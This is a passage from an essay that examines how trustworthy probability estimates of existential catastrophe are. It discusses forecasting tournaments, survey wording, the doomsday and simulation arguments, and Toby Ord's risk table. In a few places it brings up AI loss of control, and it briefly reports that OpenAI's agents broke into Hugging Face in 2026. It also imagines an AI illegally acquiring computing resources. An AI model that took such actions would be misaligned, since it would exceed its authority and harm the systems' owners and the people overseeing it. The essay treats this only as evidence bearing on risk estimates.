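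Gross exaggeration would be easier to catch. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the 1% looks too high, because the chance of that result would be only

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a habit of overestimating rare events "simply empirically undetectable". But no one can assemble 300 independent events that resemble human extinction, and a person who estimates lottery-like odds carefully might not take the same care when estimating the risk of extinction.

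They also claim that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of the range, because the log score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero to an event that then happens. In a footnote they say, more exactly, that such a forecaster should report the mean. Suppose a person thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%. The median of these is 0.1%, but the mean is about 3.4%. By the ordinary rules of probability, the mean is the person's overall probability for the event, so reporting it is hardly a distortion. But the example shows how much an estimate of a few per cent can depend on a single high possibility that the person can't rule out.

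Reciprocal scoring does not solve the problem either, in their view. It assumes that effort brings people closer to the truth, but effort may not help where there is little evidence to find. Future participants could guess that others will stay near the medians published after the first tournament, and their estimates would then agree more closely without becoming more accurate. The institute found that people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, but this may be partly because their own views were closer to the crowd's.

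### How wording changes the answer

The group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked different respondents about slightly different events:

| Event | Median |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
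| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 10% |

The third event is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Each person answered only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. The phrase about losing control may have raised the estimates by bringing a specific scenario to mind. All three versions include permanent disempowerment, so the 5% is closer to an estimate of existential risk than of extinction risk.

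Changing the question format had a much larger effect on the public's answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. It asked another group for odds of the form "1 in so many" and showed them examples of very unlikely events. Their median was 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times lower. People who think in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest natural answer, and the examples may have lowered the second group's estimates.

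A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff expected that asking for odds instead of percentages would have a smaller effect on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and on experts, most of whom already had settled views. A reader of the institute's announcement replied that even a much smaller effect could matter. If the change reduced the experts' answers only a thousandfold, their 3% for AI would become 0.003%.

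### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part. Half of those who answered the first question gave 5% or more, so the share of all invited researchers who would have done so could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on how the others would have answered. Neither extreme is plausible, but the sample's large size doesn't narrow the range. The survey does have one advantage over the Oxford conference, which is that AI Impacts chose people for their published AI research, regardless of their views on catastrophes.

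Differences in who responds to a survey can change its median. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 20% and the other 900 put it at 0.1%. If half of the first group and one in twenty of the second respond, the survey receives 50 high answers and 45 low ones. Its median is then 20%, while the median for all 1,000 researchers is 0.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor think selection of this kind inflates AI risk estimates at every stage. People often go into AI research because they believe it will change the world. Those who go into AI safety hear constantly about the danger. Among them, a high "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, can become a way to show loyalty. The hobby forecasting community also overlaps with the effective altruism movement. The tournament's organisers advertised for participants on the movement's forum, and 42%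 of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

One reader of the results suspected a further selection effect among the experts. Superforecasters already enjoy long forecasting exercises, but an expert with a job elsewhere has to be unusually open to odd projects to spend months debating existential risk with strangers, and might also be unusually open to odd conclusions. The experts' high drop-out rate fits this idea, though nobody tested it.

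Defenders of the estimates can reply that selection explains why a group holds a belief but doesn't show that the belief is false. People who study earthquakes are probably more interested in them than most people are, but they also know more about them. Selection also cannot easily explain the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% (about 1 in 260), because that group has few ties to effective altruism. Another reader noticed that some people who had done especially well in a yearly forecasting contest gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster, although this was only a handful of people.

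Selection can also push estimates down. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in the case for worrying. A survey of AI researchers therefore includes many people who reject or ignore that case without having heard one of its main arguments.

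That finding could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people are more likely to seek out the arguments. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the arguments to people who had not sought them out. The 2022 tournament came close to this, since many of its superforecasters had rarely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Their estimates barely changed after months of exposure to it.

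## Simulation shutdown and the doomsday argument

The doomsday argument and the simulation argument about humanity's future start from the person considering them, rather than from telescope observations, outbreak records or expert surveys. The doomsday argument uses the number of people born before you, and the simulation argument uses the number of minds like yours that future computers might run.

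### Counting people in order of birth

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the doomsday argument in the early 1980s. The astrophysicist Richard Gott and the philosopher John Leslie developed it in the 1990s, according to *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. Bostrom explained it with an example of two urns in *The Doomsday argument*, a July 1997 message to the extropians list.

One urn holds ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you don't know which is which. You draw a ball from the left urn and get number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in a million from the large one. If you began with even odds, the chance that the left urn is the small one is now

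(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.000001) ≈ 99.999%

Carter and Leslie replace the balls with people, numbered in order of birth. Writers on the argument usually assume that about 60 billion people have been born so far. (Some demographers say more than 100 billion, which would not change the next calculation.) Suppose the total will eventually be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and so on gives the smaller total a 5% chance. If you treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live, your own birth number is 1,000 times as likely with the smaller total:

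(0.05 × 1,000) ÷ (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 98%

Even in this early-doom scenario, extinction would be roughly 1,100 years away if the remaining 140 billion people were born at a rate of about 130 million a year.

The result depends heavily on which long future you compare with the short one. Only the larger total varies in the table; the prior stays at 5% and the smaller total at 200 billion.

| Larger possible total | Chance of the smaller total after the argument |
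|---|---|
| 400 billion | 9.5% |
| 2 trillion | 34% |
| 20 trillion | 84% |
| 200 trillion | 98% |

The doomsday argument adjusts a prior probability of extinction that has to come from somewhere else, so it gives no estimate by itself. It also doesn't help rank the dangers, because it raises the odds of an asteroid impact and of an AI catastrophe by the same factor if both would end humanity at the same time.

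Gott's version does without the prior. He assumed that we are equally likely to be living at any point in humanity's whole lifespan. If humanity is 200,000 years old, the chance that it ends within the next 100 years is then

100 ÷ (200,000 + 100) ≈ 0.05%

But the same rule gives a very different answer if it counts births instead of years. With 60 billion people born so far and about 13 billion due in the next century, the chance becomes

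13 ÷ (60 + 13) ≈ 18%

The second answer is more than 350 times the first, because far more people are born each year now than in most of the past. The rule does not determine which to count, and it leaves out everything else we know about the dangers. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) rejects Gott's version as incorrect.

### Are you a random human?

George Sowers, a critic of the doomsday argument, objects that you were not picked at random from all of human history. He compares your position to counting balls out of an urn one at a time. If someone interrupts you after the seventh ball, you know only that the urn holds at least seven. Likewise, he argues, your place in the order of human births shows only that at least 60 billion people will have lived.

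Bostrom, in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, replies that the argument requires the "Self-Sampling Assumption", not a real lottery. This assumption holds that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. He also points out that "I am the 60 billionth person" gives more information than "at least 60 billion people will have lived", and that the argument depends on the difference.

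Bostrom supports the assumption with a story about a dungeon of 100 numbered cells. A machine tosses a coin and creates one person in each of the first ten cells if the coin lands tails, or in all 100 if it lands heads. You are one of these people, and you know how the machine works but can't yet see your cell number. You then learn that it is between 1 and 10. Everyone would have such a number after tails but only a tenth would after heads, so Bostrom calculates that the probability of tails is 10 in 11.

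Several critics avoid the doomsday conclusion with a rival rule, the "Self-Indication Assumption". It says that your existence is itself evidence that many people exist. In the dungeon, the two rules give these probabilities for tails:

| | Self-Sampling Assumption alone | With the Self-Indication Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Before you learn your cell number | 1 in 2 | 1 in 11 |
| After you learn that it is between 1 and 10 | 10 in 11 | 1 in 2 |

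The same applies to humanity's future. Your existence makes a total of 200 trillion people 1,000 times more likely, and your birth number makes it 1,000 times less likely, so the probability stays at its prior of 5%.

Bostrom thinks this rule creates a worse problem than it solves, and illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to run an experiment to choose between two theories of the universe. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because one theory implies a trillion times as many observers and must therefore be about a trillion times as probable. In comments on the papers in *Preprint archive*, Bostrom complains that most defenders of the rule have not addressed this problem. The physicist Ken Olum has addressed it, and accepts the philosopher's conclusion.

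The existence of other civilisations would also weaken the argument. Bostrom (1997) told the extropians that it would not work if a short-lived race and a long-lived race both existed. Each would have one person with your birth number, so you could not tell from the number which race you belonged to. Olum, Joshua Knobe and Alexander Vilenkin later argued that in an infinite universe the doomsday argument can apply only to dangers that shorten the lives of civilisations in general, not to those that affect ours alone.

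Bostrom does not accept the doomsday conclusion. He wrote in 2002 that the argument might be sound in theory, but that our situation does not meet some of the conditions for applying it. The main difficulty is choosing the reference class, the group of observers from which you imagine yourself drawn. The probability shifts towards an early end if the group includes everyone who will ever live, but not if it includes only people born before 2100, because that group is the same whether the future is short or long. Nobody has shown that a rational person must choose the wider group, so the argument is too weak to justify changing any extinction estimate.

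### The simulation argument

Bostrom's other argument about observers concerns "ancestor-simulations", which are computer simulations of the whole mental history of a civilisation's forebears. It assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, a view that many philosophers of mind share but some reject. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimates that simulating every human mind that has ever lived would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it would need at most a millionth of a second. (Multiplying his inputs actually gives about ten times as many operations, which makes no practical difference.)

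The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

f = pN ÷ (pN + 1)

where p is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman, and N is the average number of ancestor-simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs. For every original history there are pN simulated ones. The number of people in each history cancels out, provided that civilisations that run simulations had about as many ancestors as those that don't. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a repair in 2011 for cases where that is not so.

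| p | N | f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Bostrom thinks that any posthuman civilisation interested in such simulations could run an enormous number of them. The fraction f will then be close to 1 unless p is tiny or almost no posthuman civilisation is interested. At least one of three things must therefore be true:

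1. Almost all civilisations at our level die out or stall before they become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Under Bostrom's "bland indifference principle", if a fraction x of people like you live in simulations and you have no evidence about whether you are one of them, you should assign probability x to being one. He compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA with no visible effects. If 30% of people carry it and you have not been tested, you should give yourself a 30% chance of carrying it.

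This principle assumes less than the doomsday argument does. The doomsday argument requires you to reason as if you might have been born at any time, even though you know roughly where you come in the order of human births. You have no comparable information about whether you are in a simulation. Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, still object to the principle.

The simulation argument concludes only that at least one of the three alternatives is true, so a person can accept it while thinking the third, that we live in a simulation, very unlikely. In the abstract of an early draft, Bostrom (2001) aimed the argument at other transhumanists. He described a "transhumanist dogma" that our descendants have a good chance of becoming posthumans who run ancestor-simulations, and argued that anyone who believed it should also believe that they were probably in a simulation already.

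In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's belief roughly evenly among the three alternatives, which gives a chance of about one in three that we are simulated. His indifference principle does not support this division, since by his own account it covers uncertainty about which observer you are but not, in general, about which theory is true. The one in three is his judgement about three poorly understood possibilities. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gave the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and said he usually avoids a specific number, partly because it could suggest false precision.

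### From simulation to shutdown

Living in a simulation is not a disaster in itself. For extinction to follow, someone also has to switch the simulation off:

chance of shutdown this century = chance that we are simulated × chance of shutdown this century if we are

Nobody has data for the second factor. The table uses one in three for the first factor and a range of values for the second.

| Chance of shutdown this century if we are simulated | Overall chance |
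|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 |

The highest result for the probability of shutdown is 100,000 times the lowest, and the simulation argument gives no reason to prefer any row. The lowest is one-thirtieth of the probability of a collision with an undiscovered 1 km asteroid, and the highest equals Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic.

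Humanity's long survival rules out high values for the risk from natural hazards, but it rules out the higher values for simulation shutdown only if the simulators really ran all 200,000 years and the risk has stayed the same. Bostrom mentions that simulators could skip periods and supply false memories of them. He also suggests that they might end a simulation just before its inhabitants became posthuman, because simulating a posthuman civilisation could take too much computing power. In that case, past survival would be no guide to the risk in the coming centuries.

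Bostrom anticipated in 2002 that some readers would think it frivolous to list a possibility as philosophical as simulation shutdown beside nuclear war. He answered that people should base these judgements on reasons rather than intuition, and that leaving shutdown out would be "intellectually dishonest" until someone refuted the simulation argument. The Future of Humanity Institute's website also mentioned shutdown, alongside nuclear arms races and climate change, as a possible source of significant risk. But shutdown was not among the dangers in the published results of the institute's 2008 survey of its conference guests.

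Bostrom's answer is a good reason to mention shutdown but a poor one for ranking it third, above superintelligence and engineered pathogens. The simulation argument supports giving some probability to the idea that we live in a simulation. To rank the danger, Bostrom also needed to estimate how often simulators shut their simulations down, and he gave no grounds for an estimate. Without one, the risk could be anywhere from negligible to enormous, even if we had proof that we are simulated.

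### Is it dangerous to find out?

The philosopher Preston Greene writes in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that people might cause a shutdown either by running ancestor-simulations of their own or by testing whether they live in a simulation.

The first danger comes from nested simulations. The simulators' machine has to do the work of every computer inside the simulation. If every simulated civilisation ran a million simulations, each containing civilisations that did the same, the computation required would soon exceed any machine's capacity. The simplest remedy is to end any simulation whose inhabitants are about to start their own.

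Greene illustrates the problem with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate her own past life many times over. It ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program. Suppose there would be a million copies, all of whom decide as the original does. Running the program is worth 1 to the original, being shut down is worth −1 to a copy, and not running it is worth 0 to anyone. If Margaret decides to run it, she is almost certainly a copy, and her expected result is

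(1 − 1,000,000) ÷ 1,000,001 ≈ −1

so she does better to leave the program alone. That is the advice of evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it reveals about the world. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an act brings about, has more trouble with the case. The surer Margaret is that she will refrain, the surer she can be that she is the original, and the safer it seems to run the program after all.

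Greene thinks that humanity may be in a similar position and should also refrain from running ancestor-simulations. If other civilisations reason the same way, almost none of them run such simulations, so we are probably not in one. Our decision to refrain would then be evidence that we were never in danger of being shut down.

The second danger is more immediate, because physicists have already proposed a test. Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage suggested examining very energetic cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid, as it might be in a simple simulation. Greene compares this to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. A negative result would show very little, since a good simulation could hide the grid. A positive result might make the simulation useless for studying how unsimulated people behave, and the simulators might end it. Greene calls his conclusions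 provisional but thinks scientists should consider the risk before they run such tests.

Because the simulators' motives are unknown, one could also argue the opposite. Simulators who suspected that they were simulated themselves might be especially curious about civilisations that discover the truth, and might shut down those that never look. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that simulators should expect simulated people to wonder about simulation, since their own civilisation probably did. On that view, they would have no more reason to panic about it than about a simulated society developing science.

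Bostrom agrees with Greene that people should probably not carry out a test that could settle whether we live in a simulation. He doubts that anyone could design one, because the simulators could fake the results. He considers philosophical discussion safe, since unsimulated civilisations would have the same discussions and reach the same conclusions.

Greene denies that his argument is a new version of Pascal's Wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile however unlikely God's existence is. His argument uses only finite losses and a specific possibility. The distinction is fair, but he still needs the probability that a successful test would cause a shutdown, which nobody can estimate. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad 2023) later reviewed the wider connections between large simulations of societies and catastrophic risk.

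### What simulated physics could tell us

A common objection is that the simulation argument undermines itself. Bostrom uses known physics to show that future computers could run simulations. But if we are in a simulation, our physics may describe only the simulated world, and the computers that run it may obey different laws.

Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, then simulations are possible and the third alternative is true. If we are not, our physics is reliable and the original reasoning stands. Either way, at least one of the three alternatives holds. This seems a good defence of the simulation argument, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the risk of shutdown. For that, we would need to know what the simulators want, how much computing power they have and what resources it takes to run. Evidence from inside the simulation may be no guide to any of these.

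Another critic, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza, argued in 2025 that simulating our universe would be nearly impossible. Bostrom replies that simulators need only produce convincing appearances, and could fill in the details when somebody looked. This reply weakens Vazza's objection, but it also means ordinary observations could hardly count against the hypothesis.

Some observations could indirectly change the probability that we are simulated. If our civilisation came close to technological maturity with no serious danger in sight, the first alternative would become less likely and the other two more likely. If people were about to switch on their own ancestor-simulations, the third would become very likely. But even proof that we were simulated would only raise the first factor in the shutdown estimate from one in three to one, tripling the estimate. The uncertainty about the second factor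 is much larger, covering a 100,000-fold range.

The idea also has few practical consequences. Bostrom says people in a simulation should do roughly what they should do anyway, such as brush their teeth and be kind. Hanson has written about how to live in a simulation, but Bostrom finds his arguments weak and partly offset by other considerations. Greene's advice not to build simulations or test whether we live in one is the clearest precaution proposed, but it could be the wrong one if the simulators value curiosity.

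### Is AI risk the same kind of claim?

Critics of AI risk estimates have some reason to group them with estimates of simulation shutdown. Bostrom listed the two risks next to each other in 2002, when estimates of both rested on a chain of reasoning about technology that did not exist. There are no past cases of either to count. As with the shutdown rate, there is still no data on the last steps towards extinction from AI, such as how often machines that had taken control would kill everyone.

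Researchers can now observe some of the earlier steps in the argument for AI risk. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and investigators have examined what OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Such evidence can raise or lower an estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study, sceptics said that one test result would raise their estimate of AI risk about tenfold. No one has proposed a comparable finding about how often simulators shut simulations down.

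People can also influence the outcome in the case of AI, because they decide what to build, how to train and test it, and whether to release it. An AI system's goals may be hard to discover, but developers can run experiments on the system. If simulators exist, we can't experiment on them, and we don't know whether a given action would please them, annoy them or go unnoticed.

The comparison with shutdown undermines the claim that AI catastrophe deserves a high probability merely because nobody has refuted the argument for it. The same reasoning would equally support a high probability of shutdown. Critics are right to reject it, but this is no reason to dismiss the measurements and experiments. That evidence does not show that the AI risk is high, and the estimates should fall if better tests find that AI systems are easy to control.

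## Whether these probabilities belong on the same scale

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord published a table of his estimates of the chance that each major hazard would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He put AI at 1 in 10 and asteroids at 1 in a million. Defenders of such tables say that people have to compare dangers to decide which to prioritize. Critics reply that the two numbers come from different kinds of reasoning, and that printing them side by side makes a guess about AI seem as reliable as a measurement.

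### Ord's table

These are Ord's main figures. The last column compares each with the figure for asteroids and comets.

| Hazard | Chance in the next 100 years | Times the asteroid figure |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| All natural hazards, without disease | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
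| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 | 20,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 33,000 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | 33,000 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| Everything together | 1 in 6 | 170,000 |

AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of* (2020) explains that the total for natural hazards is low because humanity has survived some 2,000 centuries. Michael Aird discusses most of the man-made risks in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020). The "other" row covers nanotechnology, lasting dystopias, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments. All the figures are for existential catastrophe, so they include disasters that leave survivors.

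If the hazards are independent, the rows combine to a total risk of about 18%, close to Ord's 1 in 6. Almost all of that comes from dangers with little or no data. Removing every natural hazard would lower the total by about 0.01 percentage points, while changing the AI figure to 1 in 1,000 would halve it.

The case for a common scale starts from the need to set priorities. Suppose a foundation has $10 million to divide among asteroid surveys, disease monitoring and AI research. However it divides the money, it has in effect compared the three. If it spends nothing on AI because it refuses to estimate the risk, the result is the same as if it had put the risk at zero. A table limited to measurable hazards would also consist largely of dangers that humanity has survived for 200,000 years.

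Aird says that a table of estimates helps readers find exactly where they disagree with its author. Aird also built a public database of such estimates and warns users about the estimates' limitations. Ord likewise told readers not to treat his numbers as completely objective or precise, because they were meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

Ord writes in his caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird found this surprisingly precise for such a subject. A reader suggested that it might reflect rounding, since a number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Whatever Ord meant, the same margin can't be right for every row. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. Astronomers disagree much less about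 how often large asteroids hit.

Aird also could not tell whether the AI row covers only systems that seize power against their makers' wishes, or also systems that obey a tyrant or make a catastrophic mistake while trying to help. Two people could therefore both answer 1 in 10 while estimating the risk of different disasters.

Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord repeated his figures for climate, nuclear war, pandemics and AI and said none had moved far. He thought the climate risk had fallen, partly because scientists had narrowed the likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The range had been 1.5 to 4.5°C for 40 years and was now 2.5 to 4°C, which makes extreme warming less probable. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the prospect of a new arms race and a collapse in funding for arms-control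 work. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction.

His estimate for nuclear war also involves a lot of judgement. He said that scientists knew of no way an all-out war with the arsenals of the time could cause human extinction, and had no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation. The 1 in 1,000 figure must therefore mostly allow for larger arsenals or for effects that scientists have missed.

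### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a theory that people have good reason to trust, or personal judgement.

Car insurers can estimate risks well from past cases, though their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count. Past cases work less well in politics. Greece's possible exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but Tetlock, the psychologist behind the 2022 tournament, noted that a forecaster could still compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these shows whether anyone will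 build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They concede that no reference class, or set of comparable cases, is ever clearly correct, so AI and car accidents differ only in degree.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the second way of estimating a probability with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes can give exact odds of catching a suspect because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Asteroid researchers can similarly use physics and records of thousands of small impacts to calculate how often large ones should happen. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far shakier than those about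 asteroids, and point out that such models do not address loss of control.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read forecasters' reasons in a 2022 tournament and found ordinary speculation, such as the idea that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

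They object only to using such forecasts in public policy, and don't mind if academics make them or companies use them. Their reason is that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification that doesn't depend on beliefs they could reasonably reject. They also support forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects, because a track record can show who makes those well.

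Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the chance of an impact, but they make the asteroid case sound more complete than it is. Researchers can partly model a collapse of farming, which would be a global catastrophe, but nobody has data on whether anyone would survive it. The chance that an undiscovered 1 km asteroid hits Earth this century is 1 in 100,000, and getting from there to Ord's 1 in a million requires guessing that one such collision in ten would end humanity's prospects.

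One of their readers noticed that NASA's impact odds leave out any attempt at deflection, which gives a clear baseline for judging how much a mission would help. AI risk has no such baseline, because AI wouldn't exist without human activity and companies work to make their products controllable anyway. An estimate of AI risk must therefore include a guess about how hard people will try to prevent a disaster, so two estimates can differ because their authors disagree about either the technology or that effort.

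### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The physicist David Deutsch objects more generally that nobody can give odds for events that depend on knowledge people have yet to create. If we could foresee how a scientist in 2050 will make AI safe, we would already know how to do it. According to *Book Review*, an essay on his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch also thinks science progresses by finding theories that explain more, not by making us more certain of correct theories.

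The development of COVID-19 vaccines gives his objection some support. Ord recalls that experts agreed a vaccine would take at least a couple of years, but that several were ready within one. Any forecast in early 2020 of the pandemic's course depended on discoveries that nobody had yet made.

But governments had to decide how many vaccine factories to build before they knew whether any vaccine would work, and a rough probability was more useful to them than none. Such forecasts are still needed, though Deutsch's objection is a good reason to expect large errors in them.

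The objection also applies beyond AI, because future inventions will affect whether people can stop an engineered virus or deflect a large asteroid. Only the asteroid's orbit is safely outside its scope. Anyone who accepts the objection should therefore also doubt Ord's figures for pandemics, and his figures for asteroids if they allow for deflection. Nor does the objection justify predicting that AI will turn out well. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* points out that Deutsch's own optimism is not a prediction that the best outcome is the most likely.

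### When evidence cannot settle an argument

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. It accepts that probabilities are degrees of belief and that people should revise them by Bayes's rule. It calls a probability "canonical" if people with different but reasonable scientific views would all reach nearly the same number after seeing the evidence. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical, even for an impact larger than any humans have seen, but the essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not.

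The argument uses Bayes's rule in the form

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one view is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will turn out to be deadly, and Ben thinks there is a 90% chance. They watch AI for a year and nothing terrible happens. If a quiet year was equally likely whether or not AI will turn out to be deadly, Ann stays at 10% and Ben at 90%, and ten more such years would not change that.

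Now suppose they disagree by the same amount about whether an asteroid will hit Earth. A telescope takes a measurement that is 1,000 times as likely if the asteroid will miss as it is if the asteroid will hit. Later, the telescope takes another, equally informative measurement.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an impact at the start | 10% | 90% |
| After the first measurement | 0.01% | 0.9% |
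| After the second | 0.00001% | 0.0009% |

Ben's odds are 81 times Ann's, as they were at the start, but both are now practically certain that the asteroid will miss. Their starting beliefs no longer matter for any decision they are likely to face.

The essay adds that some evidence may move people's estimates further apart. Suppose a new AI model finds many unknown security holes in widely used software. Ann takes this as a warning that will push governments to act before anything worse happens, so she halves her odds of disaster. Ben takes it as a sign that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, so he doubles his. If both do the arithmetic correctly, Ann goes from 10% to about 5%, and Ben from 90% to about 95%.

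The essay argues that averaging over many theories, including moderate ones, does not solve this problem, because the weights in the average also depend on the framework. It uses a rule from computer science that gives more weight to simpler theories, meaning those that can be expressed by shorter programs. Each extra binary digit in the program halves the weight, so a theory that needs ten more digits than its rival gets about a thousandth of the weight. But the length of the program depends on the programming language. Disaster may be easier to describe in Yudkowsky's concepts than in someone else's, so changing the concepts can shift the weight of a whole group of theories at once.

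The size of the shift is limited because a program can be translated from one language into another, and the limit depends on the length of the translation. The essay shows how a large disagreement could persist, but not how large it has to be, because it does not estimate that length for any two real views about AI.

The loss in an existential catastrophe is, by definition, permanent. Nobody could confirm this by watching for a limited time, because a recovery might always come later. Anyone who counts such catastrophes in simulated futures therefore has to decide how long to wait for a recovery, and different people will choose different rules.

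This criticism of existential risk estimates is fair, but it applies to asteroids as well as AI, since a civilisation that collapsed after an impact might also recover a thousand years later. Estimates of extinction risk largely avoid the problem, because human extinction leaves little room for dispute about the outcome.

### Does evidence about AI favour either side?

The example of Ann and Ben depends entirely on the assumption that evidence about AI fits both views equally well. This is true of only some of the evidence, though *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* presents it as a feature of the problem.

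Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die once somebody builds a superintelligence, so a year in which nobody builds one hardly tests their view. But the essay claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave everyone's starting beliefs intact. That would be wrong if those years included superintelligent machines built by methods like today's, because the prediction that such machines kill everyone would have failed.

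Other observations slightly favour one side. The AI results in the 2022 tournament were two to four times as likely on the experts' view of AI progress as on the superforecasters'. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was probably somewhat more likely if AI is hard to control than if it is easy. Weak evidence adds up when people agree on its direction. Five independent findings, each twice as likely on the deadly view, would raise Ann's probability from 10% to 78% and Ben's from 90% to 99.7%.

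In practice, people have changed their estimates much less. Even assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at only 1%. In its 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute found no observation likely to bring sceptics and worried experts much closer by 2030. The essay is therefore close to right about the last steps of the argument, from powerful machines to the end of humanity, but wrong about the earlier steps, where tests and incidents do provide evidence.

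In his talk, Ord kept his AI estimate the same because the developments he thought mattered roughly cancelled out. The leading systems had changed from game-playing agents, trained to win against any opponent, to language models, which were not inherently agents and had been trained on a vast amount of text about human values. He found that partly reassuring, although a model can have information about human values without being guided by them. The new race between the largest technology companies worried him, but he welcomed the interest from governments. Someone whose evidence points both ways will give the same number as someone with no evidence, but the first person can still learn from the next observation. Since the talk, companies have turned language models into agents, which weakens one of his reasons for reassurance.

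The essay's remedy is for rivals to agree in advance on what a specific observation would mean. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of computing resources illegally and without human help. Both sides would have to agree that such an event must come before a catastrophe, and that seeing it should raise the estimate.

Suppose Ann and Ben agree that this has a 50% chance of happening within five years if the deadly view is right and a 2.5% chance if it is wrong.

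| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 90% |
| If it happens | 69% | 99% |
| If it does not happen | 5% | 82% |

Even five quiet years would now be evidence, because they are no longer equally likely under the two views. But the test would bring the two estimates together only if the event happened. If it did not, Ben would still be at 82%, so they would need several such tests.

### Numbers for events that happen only once

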